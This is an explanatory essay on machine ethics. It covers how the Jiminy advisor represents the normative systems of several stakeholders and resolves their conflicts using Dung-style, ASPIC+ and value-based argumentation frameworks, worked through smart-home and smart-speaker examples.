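# Representing Stakeholders' Normative Theories in Argumentation Frameworks for Machine Ethics

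## What does it mean to let stakeholders supply a machine's ethics?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave acceptably toward people. The older field of computer ethics mostly studies what people do with computers. But some machines now choose between actions on their own, and some of those choices help or hurt someone, so these machines need a source of moral guidance. One line of work, which began in 2019, takes this guidance from several parties. The user, the manufacturer and the lawmaker each supply moral rules, and a formal system of arguments and counterarguments determines what the rules jointly recommend.

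Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, introduced the idea with the example of a house that has internal cameras and an air-quality system to monitor carbon monoxide. The system detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, and possession is illegal where the family lives. The house can do nothing, alert only the adults, or alert the police as well. The family, the company that built the house and the legal system may each want a different response, and each has some claim to a say. They are the *stakeholders*, the people and institutions whose moral views the system must take into account.

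Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Jiminy Advisor*, the successor to the 2019 paper, that a system that takes its ethics from a single stakeholder will favour that stakeholder and underplay everyone else's interests. A company could build a device that reports every offence its owner commits, but they doubt that anyone would buy it. Their other example is more awkward because the conflict is between one person's own preferences. As a pedestrian, she would prefer cars that hit a wall and kill their one passenger rather than run down several people in the street, but as a customer she would rather not own such a car. Declaring that pedestrians matter more than passengers does not make her want to drive her children to school in it.

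### Kinds of ethical agent

Machines can be "ethical" in several senses, and the usual terms for them come from the philosopher James Moor. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguishes four kinds of agent. An *ethical-impact agent* has morally significant effects, whether or not anyone intended them, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. For example, cockpit alarms warn pilots that the ground is near, and a cash machine checks the account and pays out the right amount. Moor later calls this a built-in virtue in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, where his example of a built-in vice is a computer that a virus has turned into a spam sender.

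An *explicit ethical agent* applies general principles to varied situations and can resolve conflicts between them. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics, and not merely according to ethics. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor wanted the field to aim at explicit agents, because implicit ones seemed too little to settle for and full ones might never exist.

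Moor also allowed that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree, and the stakeholder proposal is a borderline case. In 2019 Liao and colleagues reasoned that the designers of an implicit agent can merge everyone's concerns into one ethical theory by hand, in advance. An explicit agent makes moral decisions as it runs, so it has to combine the stakeholders' views as it runs too, and that was the problem they set out to solve. By 2023 they held instead that their component, attached to an agent with no moral reasoning of its own, yields an *implicit* agent, because the component labels the agent's options from outside. They follow Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), whose *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* treats an agent as implicit as long as it does not use its own autonomy to tell right from wrong. On Moor's wording one could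 just as well call the whole machine explicit, since it contains a procedure that applies general rules to a particular situation and settles their conflicts. The label matters little, because either way the moral rules are kept separate from the planner and the sensors, and people can in principle read and edit them.

### Theories, norms and values

Normative theories, norms and values are distinct. A *normative theory* is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) compares three families: consequentialism, which judges an action by its results; deontology, which judges it by whether it accords with a moral rule or duty; and virtue ethics, which judges it by what a virtuous person would do. A *norm* is a rule that leads from conditions to an obligation, a permission or a classification, such as "if a child behaves badly, the parents should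 be alerted". A *value* is a good that a norm promotes or protects, such as privacy or health. Dignum describes a practical hierarchy in which designers translate values into norms and norms into concrete requirements for the machine.

People can share an ethical theory, a set of values or a norm without sharing the other two. A theory without values gives a machine little guidance. A consequentialist system should bring about the best for the most people, but Dignum points out that "best" may mean wealth, health or sustainability depending on the case. Shared values do not settle much either. She cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found that moral values are fairly consistent across cultures but their order of priority is not. People with opposed theories can also endorse the same norm. A utilitarian mother may want the house to alert her because early intervention prevents harm,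 while a Kantian father may want the same alert because parents have duties toward their children.

### From the designer's theory to the stakeholders' norms

The obvious way to build a moral machine is to choose a moral theory and program it in. Dignum mentions an automatic medicine dispenser that doesn't have enough of a drug for two patients. It might give the dose to the patient who would gain most under one theory, and to the patient with the prior claim under another. If the theory is built in, the programmer's answer binds the hospital and both patients, none of whom chose it.

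Liao and colleagues proposed in 2019 to leave the choice of theory to the stakeholders. Since no parent or legislator can be on call for every device, each stakeholder gets an *avatar*, a stored model that represents them when the system decides. The avatars form a "moral council", whose role Liao and colleagues compare to that of Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's companion. The computer represents each stakeholder as a *normative system*, a set of norms together with the language that expresses them.

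The researchers wrote three normative theories for the smart home. The parents' norms classify smoking marijuana as bad behaviour, require the house to alert the parents to such behaviour, and forbid it to alert the police once the parents know. The manufacturer wants to obey the law and do good to its customers, which includes not reporting them to the police unless the law requires it. The law classifies a minor's smoking as illegal and requires the house to alert the police to anything illegal. The teenager, who belongs to the family but is not grouped with the parents as a stakeholder, adds the exception that if the smoking has a medical purpose, nobody may infer that it is illegal.

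To reach a decision, the house's system builds arguments from the stakeholders' norms and looks for a set of arguments that can be accepted together. The paper rejects majority voting and any fixed ranking in which the law always outranks the manufacturer's image, or the user's wishes always outrank the regulator's guidelines. "The ethical reasoning is therefore not hardwired into the system," it concludes.

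Stakeholders give the system norms, not the moral theories that may have led to them. Liao and colleagues say in the 2023 article that normative systems let them abstract from whatever moral theory a stakeholder holds, and that a stakeholder may hold none. This makes it easy to stay neutral between theories, but the house could not distinguish a utilitarian mother from a Kantian father who gave it the same norms, even in a case where their reasons would lead them to disagree.

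Second, the builders still make morally significant choices. They decide who counts as a stakeholder, which vocabulary the stakeholders share, and when a set of arguments is good enough to act on. The 2019 version also takes a ranking of values as given, and stakeholders have to foresee the situations for which they write norms. Liao and colleagues concede this last limit and compare it to legislation, which lawmakers amend when a new danger appears.

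In an extended abstract of the 2023 article, Liao, Pardo and colleagues consider the objection that, if someone has to identify the sensitive situations in advance anyway, every conflict could be resolved before the device ships. They reply that stakeholders change over the life of a device. Their reply includes two of the three benefits that advocates claim for keeping the ethics separate from the machine. One is transparency, because people can see which stakeholder supported which decision. Another is reuse, because operators can add or remove stakeholders, or widen and narrow the range of situations, without building a new agent. The remaining benefit is a better way to handle disagreement, because the system can use the content of the norms to settle a conflict before anyone has to rank the parties.

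So far, worked examples and proofs about the formalism support the claims about transparency, disagreement and reuse, but the claims have not yet been tested by observing families, companies and regulators use it. A test of transparency would check whether people who read the trace learn why the decision was right or wrong. A test of how well the formalism handles disagreement would measure how often the arguments settle anything before someone imposes a ranking. Reuse is the most straightforward to test, by replacing one set of norms with another and seeing what breaks.

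### Arguments and attacks

One reason to use argumentation rather than ordinary logic is that someone can accept an argument's premises and still reject its conclusion. *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader (Prakken, 2025), gives the example of two people disputing whether a newspaper may report a politician's illness. The first argues that health is a private matter and that newspapers may not publish private matters against a person's will. The second accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion, arguing that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the disease might affect the minister's work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The first replies that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that the privacy principle takes priority in this case.

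The conclusion holds at first, then fails, then holds again, although nobody has withdrawn a premise. This cannot happen in classical logic, which is *monotonic*, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Moral rules rarely come with a complete list of their exceptions, so a system that reasons with them has to be able to retract conclusions.

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced this kind of dispute to very little. An *argumentation framework* is a pair (Ar, Att), where Ar is a set of arguments and Att is a relation that records which argument attacks which. One can draw it as a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. What the arguments contain plays no part. Two notions do most of the work:

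- A set S of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S *defends* an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B.

A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. An *extension* is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under some stated rule, and Dung defined four rules:

- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
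- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

A small example from the smart home has three arguments. Argument A is that the police should be alerted, because a minor's smoking is illegal and illegal behaviour calls for the police. Argument B is that the smoking is medical, so nobody may infer that it is illegal. Argument C is that an observation shows the smoking is recreational. C attacks B, and B attacks A.

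Nothing attacks C, so even the empty set defends it. The set {C} then defends A, because A's only attacker is B and C attacks B. The set {A, C} defends no further arguments, so the process stops. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends, so F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The grounded extension is the set reached by starting from the empty set and applying F until the result stops changing. Here it is {A, C}, which is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension. B's attack alone would rule out A, but C attacks B and so makes A acceptable again, which is called *reinstatement*.

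Dung uses an old example about Richard Nixon in which two arguments attack each other. Argument A is that Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and argument B is that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so {A} and {B} are both admissible. A and B conflict, so they cannot be accepted together, and {A} and {B} are two separate preferred extensions. The grounded extension is built up from the empty set, starting with arguments that have no attackers. Both arguments here are attacked, so it stays empty.

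| Framework | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, B attacks A | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| A and B attack each other | ∅, {A}, {B} | ∅ | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} |
| A attacks itself | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | none |

The last row is Dung's proof that stable extensions may fail to exist. Preferred extensions always exist, although the only one may be empty.

For a moral advisor, choosing between these rules means choosing how to treat disagreement. The full smart-home example has five arguments. The law's argument for calling the police is in mutual attack with both the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments, while the observation defeats the medical exception, as above. Liao and colleagues find two preferred extensions, both containing the observation. One also contains the law's argument, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's.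 The grounded extension contains only the observation, so a house that followed it would conclude that the smoking is recreational but have no advice about the police. Liao and colleagues choose preferred extensions because they want to accept as many arguments as possible, and they then need a ranking of values to pick between the two.

A sceptical approach does not have to use the grounded extension, though. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, call an argument *credulously* justified if it belongs to at least one extension of the chosen kind and *sceptically* justified if it belongs to all of them. An argument can belong to every preferred extension without belonging to the grounded one. Suppose that "tell only the parents" and "tell only the police" attack each other, that both attack "delete the recording", and that "delete the recording"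 attacks "keep the recording". The grounded extension is again empty, but "keep the recording" belongs to both preferred extensions because each contains an argument that attacks "delete the recording". The house can therefore keep the recording even if the dispute over whom to tell is unresolved.

A new argument can also break a tie without any ranking. Dung opens with two speakers whose countries are at war. The first blames the other's government for blocking negotiations, since it does not recognise his own. The second answers that his government does not recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. Nothing attacks this new argument, and it attacks the second speaker's only argument, so the grounded extension now consists of everything the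 first speaker has said. Dung sums this up with the proverb "The one who has the last word laughs best". The Jiminy advisor relies on the same effect when it pools the stakeholders' arguments before it ranks any stakeholder.

The example should make us a little uneasy, because the charge of terrorism won because no one answered it, and the graph does not represent whether the charge is true. In a council of avatars, a stakeholder who failed to foresee an argument has no reply to it and so loses by default.

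### What the graph leaves out

Dung's theory takes the arguments and the attacks between them as given. It doesn't specify how to build an argument from rules and facts, or when one argument attacks another. *Structured argumentation* specifies both, and ASPIC+ is among its best-known frameworks. Modgil and Prakken explain its three kinds of attack with a story about a man called John.

*Undermining* attacks a premise of an argument. For example, someone might believe that John was in Holland Park this morning, know that the park is in London, and conclude that John was in London. The conclusion follows necessarily from the premises, but Jan reports that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which counts against the premise that John was in Holland Park.

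*Rebutting* attacks a conclusion. Suppose the speaker believes John was in Holland Park because they saw him while jogging there. They infer this from the sighting, on the principle that our senses are usually accurate. Jan's report supports the opposite conclusion, but doesn't rule out that the speaker saw someone.

*Undercutting* attacks the inference from a premise to its conclusion. Jan says that John was in Amsterdam on the morning of a robbery in Holland Park, but Jan turns out to be a friend of John, who is a suspect. The rule that witnesses usually speak the truth does not cover witnesses with a reason to lie, so we can no longer conclude from Jan's testimony that John was in Amsterdam, although he may have been.

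All three kinds of attack occur in the smart home example. The parents' argument and the law's argument rebut each other about involving the police. The observation of recreational use undermines the assumption of a medical purpose. The medical exception undercuts the law's argument because it challenges the inference from the teenager's smoking to its being illegal, without disputing that the teenager smokes or directly contradicting the conclusion that the smoking is illegal.

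To use ASPIC+, a modeller supplies a logical language, a set of premises and two kinds of inference rule. *Strict* rules guarantee their conclusions, while *defeasible* rules only create a presumption, as in "birds fly". Some premises are axioms, which cannot be attacked, and the rest are ordinary premises. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules until it reaches a conclusion. The contents of the trees determine which arguments attack which, so the modeller doesn't have to specify the attacks by hand. An attack can target an ordinary premise, the conclusion of a defeasible rule or the defeasible step itself. It cannot target a strict step, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction must accept its conclusion.

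ASPIC+ also allows preferences between arguments. An attack succeeds, and becomes a *defeat*, unless the attacked argument is strictly stronger than its attacker. Dung's definitions then apply to the graph of defeats. If A and B rebut each other and A is stronger, only A's attack succeeds, leaving one preferred extension instead of two. Prakken's newspaper dispute ends this way, with a reason for ranking privacy above public significance in that case.

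The added structure allows checks that the bare graph does not. Modgil and Prakken require the conclusions within an extension to be mutually consistent, and the extension to include whatever those conclusions strictly imply. These requirements cannot be stated in Dung's framework because its arguments have no conclusions. They matter for a machine that is about to act on an extension, since without them the recommendation could be both to call the police and not to call them.

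In 2019 Liao and colleagues judged the abstract level sufficient for their purposes. The 2023 advisor derives its arguments and defeats from the norms, as ASPIC+ does but with less machinery. Liao and colleagues treat every norm as defeasible and use only rebutting attacks, which they consider enough to model conflicts between norms. This makes an exception harder to argue for in the teenager's case. An undercutter could block the inference without settling whether the smoking is illegal. With rebuttal alone, a stakeholder who wants the exception has to assert and defend a contrary claim, such as that medical use counts as legal.

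## How is a stakeholder's moral view written as norms?

The simplest way to record a stakeholder's moral view is in a table. Liao and colleagues begin their 2023 account with a table that has a row for each situation and a column for each decision the machine can make: alert the authorities, alert the household, or alert nobody. A knowledge engineer, who turns what people know into something a program can use, gives each stakeholder a blank copy to fill in. Each completed row is a norm, such as "in situation 1, alert the household".

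Anyone can fill in such a table, because it takes only a judgement about each case. But someone has to fix the list of situations in advance, and it can get long. Four yes-or-no facts combine into 16 situations, and ten combine into 1,024.

Two linked tables work better, an idea that Liao and colleagues trace to the legal philosopher Alf Ross. One table records which features each situation has, and the other gives the decision for each combination of features. The features are intermediate concepts, such as privacy, ownership or blasphemy, that connect the facts to the decision. Suppose a country recognises five kinds of wedding ceremony and attaches eight rights and duties to marriage. Connecting every ceremony directly to every right and duty would take forty rules. With the concept "married" in between, five rules define it and eight more give its consequences. *Governing Governance*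 (2017), a dissertation on formal models of institutions, also treats such defining rules as a practical way to keep norms concise. This approach requires stakeholders to share a list of features, though they can still disagree about which situations have them.

The last step replaces the tables with rules. A rule includes only the facts that matter to it and applies wherever those facts hold, so a few rules cover many combinations that nobody listed. But the stakeholder no longer decides the verdict for each combination with all of its facts in view, as in a table. Each rule uses only some of the facts, so two of the stakeholder's own rules can clash in a situation, and the stakeholder has not said which should take priority. This happens to the household in the smart-speaker case below.

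### The parts of a normative system

Liao and colleagues define a stakeholder's normative system as a triple consisting of a language L, a contrariness function, and a set of norms R. The language consists of simple propositions and their negations. The contrariness function maps each proposition to the propositions that count against it. All stakeholders share the language and contrariness function, and each is responsible only for its own norms.

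A norm has the form φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ φ. The conditions on the left are its *body* and the conclusion on the right is its *head*. The commas mean "and". The language has no "or", so a stakeholder who wants the same conclusion from either of two conditions writes two norms.

A norm creates an obligation only when its condition is met. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, use the norm that people who travel by metro must have a ticket. The norm exists whether or not anyone travels, but the obligation arises only for someone who does. Many deontic logics, the logics of obligation and permission, mark an obligation with an operator, so that Op means "p is obligatory". Liao and colleagues instead label the norm's arrow to fix the status of its conclusion. This keeps the language simple, but it cannot express norms such as "if a is permitted, then b is obligatory", which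 they consider rare.

The label c marks a *constitutive* norm, which classifies a situation. The philosopher John Searle gave such norms the form "X counts as Y in context C". A signature counts as a contract when it is on a document that states the terms, but not when someone practises it on a blank sheet. The signature is a *brute fact* and the contract is an *institutional fact*. Much of a stakeholder's moral view can lie in these classifications. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), constitutive norms can define concepts like "safety" and "benevolence" within a particular normative system. Two stakeholders may therefore both require a machine to be safe but mean different things by it.

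Philosophers disagree about whether constitutive rules are more than regulative rules with added terminology. Roversi argues in *Synthese* that reducing them to regulative rules cannot explain how participants respond to the purpose of an institution. On either view, the classification is useful for the advisor because it gives people one more thing to object to. For example, someone can agree that contracts are binding but deny that a particular signature created one.

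The label r marks a *regulative* norm, which imposes an obligation, and p marks a *permissive* norm, which grants an exception to one. For example, a therapist must keep a client's confidences but may break them if the client threatens someone. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) calls an explicit permission like this one strong, and calls a permission weak if it exists only because no rule forbids the action. It treats strong permissions as able to override or block obligations, but reports that some theorists reject this because they think a strong permission only marks an action as indifferent.

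Liao and colleagues adopt the exception view and rank every permission above every obligation. The teenager in the smart home could therefore supply a norm permitting the house not to alert the police if the smoking is medical. This would cancel the obligation to alert them, though the smoking would still count as illegal.

The ranking does not depend on who grants the permission. Liao and colleagues cite the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, who observed that once a higher authority permits something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it. But this assumes a hierarchy of authorities, which the advisor starts without. Under its definitions, a manufacturer could supply the norm "if the device finds a threat, it may break the law", and this would defeat the law's norm that the device must comply. The stakeholder rankings that the advisor can add as a last resort do not prevent this, because they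 only compare arguments of the same kind.

### Why contrariness can run one way

Unlike ordinary negation, the contrariness function need not be symmetric, so p can rule out q without q ruling out p. Liao and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of weak negation in logic programming, where "not p" means only that nobody has shown p. A proof of p removes "not p", but the earlier lack of a proof does not count against that proof. Likewise, in the smart home, the observation that the smoking is recreational counts against the assumption that it is medical, but the assumption does not count against the observation.

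If q is a contrary of p, an argument for q attacks an argument for p. The attack goes both ways only if p is also a contrary of q.

### The smart speaker

The running example of the 2023 article is a speaker that listens passively and stores recordings. The stakeholders are the law (L), the household user (H) and the manufacturer (M), and the context consists of four brute facts:

- w1: the manufacturer made the speaker.
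- w2: the speaker collects user data.
- w3: the data indicate a potential critical danger to society, such as a threat to many lives.
- w4: the manufacturer is a registered company in Norway.

The only institutional fact, i1, is that the manufacturer is doing business legally in Norway. The GDPR in the table is the European Union's data protection regulation.

| Stakeholder | If | Then | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
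| Law | w1 | d1: comply with the law | regulative |
| Law | i1 | a1: comply with the GDPR | regulative |
| Household | w2 | d2: protect users' privacy | regulative |
| Household | w3 | d3: report the threat to the authorities | regulative |
| Manufacturer | w3 | a2: collect data without users' explicit permission | regulative |
| Manufacturer | w4 | i1: the manufacturer does business legally in Norway | constitutive |

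Every proposition also has its own negation as a contrary. The other contraries are these:

| Proposition | Contraries |
|---|---|
| d1: comply with the law | d2, a2 |
| d2: protect privacy | d1, a2 |
| d3: report the threat | d2 |
| a1: comply with the GDPR | a2 |
| a2: collect data without permission | a1, d2 |

Three of the conflicts are symmetric: d1 with d2, a1 with a2, and a2 with d2. The other two are one-way. Collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, and protecting privacy counts against reporting the threat, but neither holds in reverse.

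Liao and colleagues say that these conflicts follow from the meaning of the propositions. Some of them do, but it is odd that complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy while complying with the GDPR, a privacy law, does not. The one-way entry for privacy and reporting is also hard to explain by meaning, because if the speaker cannot do both, each should rule out the other.

### From norms to obligations

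*Detachment* is the step from norms and facts to conclusions. The advisor starts with the context and applies every constitutive norm whose body holds. It adds the heads to the stock of facts and repeats this until nothing new appears. Then it applies the regulative and permissive norms once each and stops. (Read literally, the article's definition lets only institutional facts trigger obligations, but its examples and its later definition of an argument let brute facts do so as well.)

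For the law, w1 triggers the first norm and yields d1. The GDPR norm is not triggered because it needs i1, which is not in the context, and the law has no constitutive norm that would produce i1. The law's only obligation is therefore to comply with the law.

Under the manufacturer's norms, w4 yields i1, which classifies the manufacturer as doing business in Norway. A second pass adds nothing, and w3 then yields a2, which obliges the speaker to collect data without permission.

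For the household, w2 yields d2 and w3 yields d3. These cannot both be accepted, because d2 is a contrary of d3. Liao and colleagues handle this conflict in two ways, with different results. First, they find the largest sets of norms whose conclusions are consistent. There are two such sets, one that requires privacy and one that requires a report. Second, they build arguments and compute preferred extensions. The argument for privacy attacks the argument for reporting and nothing attacks it back, so only privacy remains. If the two arguments attacked each other, both alternatives would remain, as they do under the first method.

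The household gave the speaker two norms but did not rank them. Their ranking came from the shared table of contraries, in the case where the household had explicitly asked for a report. In the simplest kind of table, the household would have had to choose between the norms to fill in the row headed "the speaker collects data and finds a threat".

The GDPR norm raises a different problem because it has no effect unless someone combines the law's norms with the manufacturer's, which supply the classification that makes the GDPR apply. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, concede that stakeholders cannot control how the advisor will use their norms. A manufacturer who anticipated this use could leave the classification out, so the law's representatives would be wise to write their own classification.

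### Three inferences the advisor may not make

Liao and colleagues rule out three further kinds of inference, partly to keep the computation simple. There are also moral reasons to avoid each one.

The first is reasoning by cases. If radios are forbidden in the park and in the classroom, and someone is in one or the other, it seems to follow that the radio must stay off, but the advisor does not conclude this until it has the person's location. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes a case in which such caution is right. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal odds, and a flood is coming. The rescuers can block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, and if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, the water spreads and one miner dies.

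The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, since one miner would then die, whereas guessing which shaft to block would kill five on average. Yet they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. Zucchi's *Language and logic* explains that, because the miners are in one or the other, reasoning by cases leads to the false conclusion that the rescuers ought to block at least one shaft.

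Kolodny and MacFarlane do not think that a ban on reasoning by cases is enough. From "we ought to block neither" and "if they are in A, we ought to block A", one could also infer that the miners are not in A, which is absurd. They respond by giving up the general validity of modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) also rejects it, with a different account of what "ought" means. The advisor avoids the absurd inference more simply, by applying its norms only from body to head, so it infers nothing about the facts when a conclusion fails.

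The second ban is on chaining obligations, or *deontic detachment*, which means inferring "you ought to do q" from "you ought to do p" and "if p, you ought to do q". The philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who ought to go to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He stays at home. Chaining the first two norms gives him an obligation to tell the neighbours, and the third norm gives him an obligation not to, since he stays at home. Without chaining, he has only the obligation not to tell them. His obligation to go is left out too, because Liao and colleagues hold that a violated obligation remains in force but cannot guide what to do next.

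Under the ban on chaining, if the man has not yet decided whether to go tomorrow, the advisor would not tell him to phone his neighbours today, because his going is not yet a fact. But surely he should phone if he ought to go. A separate norm that he should phone whenever they need help would clash with the third norm if he stayed at home. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, observe that in many examples chaining seems necessary to tell people what to do. They also cite a case from the philosopher John Broome in which chaining goes wrong. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It doesn't follow that you ought to eat heartily if you take no exercise. Chaining is still a standard pattern in the field, and *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) includes it among its ethical reasoning problems for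 language models.

The third ban stops the advisor from using an obligation as grounds for classifying a situation. Suppose the speaker's manufacturer has not registered in Norway but ought to. An advisor that treated this obligation as if it had been met would conclude that the company is doing business there legally and must therefore follow the GDPR. Liao and colleagues call this institutional wishful thinking. Pigozzi and van der Torre give a subtler example. A university accepts an applicant, who then counts as eligible and ought to pay the fee. Paying the fee counts as being a self-funding student. If an obligation were enough to classify a situation, every eligible student would be obliged to be self-funding, although some have grants.

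### Dilemmas and disputes about classification

Liao and colleagues define a *moral dilemma* as a case where evaluating the arguments leaves several extensions that contain conflicting obligations. For example, one stakeholder may want to alert the police and another may want to alert the parents. Two conflicting norms are not enough to make a dilemma, because a permission may remove one of the obligations. A *normative conflict* also leaves several extensions, but these contain conflicting institutional facts, as when stakeholders disagree about whether a remark counts as blasphemy.

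Pigozzi and van der Torre illustrate both kinds of conflict with an imaginary university. The university requires applicants to send a certified photocopy of their passport, but in the example Chinese law forbids making one. A Chinese applicant faces a dilemma because the two obligations are incompatible, though it is clear that the person is Chinese and is applying. Another person has a valid student card, which counts as being a student, and a suspension for plagiarism, which counts as not being one. Here the rules conflict over whether he is a student, which comes before the question of what he should do.

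Normative conflicts and dilemmas need different remedies. A better definition or more evidence might settle whether the remark is blasphemy, and then no one would need to weigh one stakeholder's wishes against another's. A normative conflict can also cause a dilemma, if the stakeholder who sees blasphemy wants the police called and the other does not. The advisor concentrates on dilemmas, so it does not have to resolve a disagreement about classification if the stakeholders would do the same thing either way.

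In the smart-speaker case, the law, the household and the manufacturer each disagree with the other two about what the speaker should do, and the advisor settles this in its later stages. There is no normative conflict over what counts as a threat, but only because Liao and colleagues treat w3 as a brute fact to keep the example short. They acknowledge that whether something is a threat in law is an institutional fact open to debate. A real speaker would pick up jokes, films and lines from plays, and much of the moral work would be deciding which of them count as threats.

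### Can norms stand in for a theory?

Liao and colleagues argue, rightly, that the public can more easily examine each stakeholder's input because norms abstract from any moral theory. A regulator who reads that the speaker should collect data without permission after it finds a threat can see that this norm is the manufacturer's and object to it, whether the manufacturer arrived at it by weighing lives against privacy or by reading a contract. Other stakeholders can also point out that the household's norms clash. But the shared language and the table of contraries need the same scrutiny, and no stakeholder is responsible for them.

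Norms are a poorer substitute for a moral theory in situations that nobody foresaw, because a theory is supposed to cover new cases. The advisor calls a situation morally sensitive if it satisfies the body of at least one regulative or constitutive norm. If none applies, the machine falls back on its ordinary program, as if the situation had no moral significance. For the smart speaker, this test can't flag situations that the norms missed. It is always true that the manufacturer made the speaker, so w1 always holds and every situation counts as sensitive. None of the six norms mentions an adult hitting a child, so if the speaker hears this happen, the advisor only has to settle the usual conflict between complying with the law and protecting privacy.

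The reasons behind a norm are also easy to lose. The mother and father, for example, want the same alert on different moral grounds. Suppose the authorities already know about a threat and a report would only expose the family. Someone who wrote the household's second norm to prevent deaths would probably drop it here, while someone who wrote it out of civic duty might keep it. Either could add an exception, but only if they thought of the case beforehand.

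Constitutive norms preserve some of the reasons. Pigozzi and van der Torre write an obligation as a triple such as (signature, contract, payment), which means that, given the signature, payment is due because there is a contract. The middle term gives the reason for the obligation, and an opponent can attack that reason. In the smart-speaker example, though, only the GDPR norm has a middle term. The other four obligations follow directly from brute facts.

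In the 2019 version, Liao and colleagues attached a value to every norm. The parents' rule against involving the police carried the label "autonomy", and the manufacturer's rule against reporting customers carried "protect privacy". The 2023 norms have no such labels, so if a stakeholder later proposes an exception to a norm, the advisor can't judge the exception against a record of the norm's purpose.

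## How do values enter the arguments, and who ranks them?

In 2019 Liao and colleagues used the value labels on the norms, together with a ranking of the values, to choose between the smart home's two preferred extensions.

Stakeholders who share a moral theory may still need to rank their values. Suppose one consequentialist wants to raise income tax to promote social equality, and another wants to lower it to promote enterprise. Each accepts the other's prediction and thinks equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which matters more, and consequentialism alone doesn't settle that. The tax example comes from Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), which doesn't specify the parties' moral theories. In his view, the dispute ends only when someone chooses between the values.

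### When an attack fails

In Dung's framework, an accepted argument defeats everything it attacks. Bench-Capon thinks this suits disputes about facts better than disputes in law and ethics, where people often grant that an opposing argument is sound and still keep their own. His *value-based argumentation framework* adds a set of values, a function val that gives each argument one value, and a set of *audiences*. An audience is a ranking of the values, and he takes the term from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman. For a given audience, A defeats B if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A). An attack between arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. Once the failed attacks are removed, Dung's definitions apply as before.

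Bench-Capon's main example is about a diabetic called Hal, who loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Close to a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. There are four arguments:

- A (life): Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives.
- B (property) attacks A: it is wrong to infringe someone's property rights.
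- C (property) attacks B: if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- D (life) attacks C: Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, since nobody should die of poverty.

Without values, D defeats C, which reinstates B, and B defeats A. So Hal was not justified, even though D supports him. With values, an audience that puts life first accepts A, B and D, because B's attack on A fails. An audience that puts property first accepts A, C and D, because D's attack on C fails. The two audiences disagree about whether Hal owes compensation, but both accept that he was justified in taking the insulin.

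Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if some audience does, and *indefensible* if none does. This test is useful for a machine that advises several stakeholders, because it can act on an objectively acceptable argument without them agreeing on a ranking of values. In the worst case, the test requires trying every ranking, and there are 2 rankings for two values and 720 for six.

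He also proves that each audience gets exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, provided that no cycle of attacks consists of arguments that all share the same value. A cycle with at least two values must contain an attack on an argument whose value ranks above the attacker's, and the cycle breaks because that attack fails.

The proviso matters more than Bench-Capon allows. People can disagree about what a single value requires, so a cycle with a single value is not the sure sign of flawed reasoning that he says it is. In the smart home, the parents and the law both appeal to the teenager's health but disagree about involving the police. If health were the only value on each side, ranking values could not settle the disagreement.

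### From debates to actions

Value-based argumentation soon became a tool for *practical reasoning*, which *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013), a survey of the field, defines as reasoning about what to do. Bench-Capon's 2003 article already contained the basic form of argument, that one should do an action in certain circumstances because it would promote some good. An opponent can deny that the circumstances hold, that the action would promote the good, or that the good is worth promoting. An opponent can also propose another action that would promote the same good, or one that would promote something better, and only this last objection requires a ranking of values.

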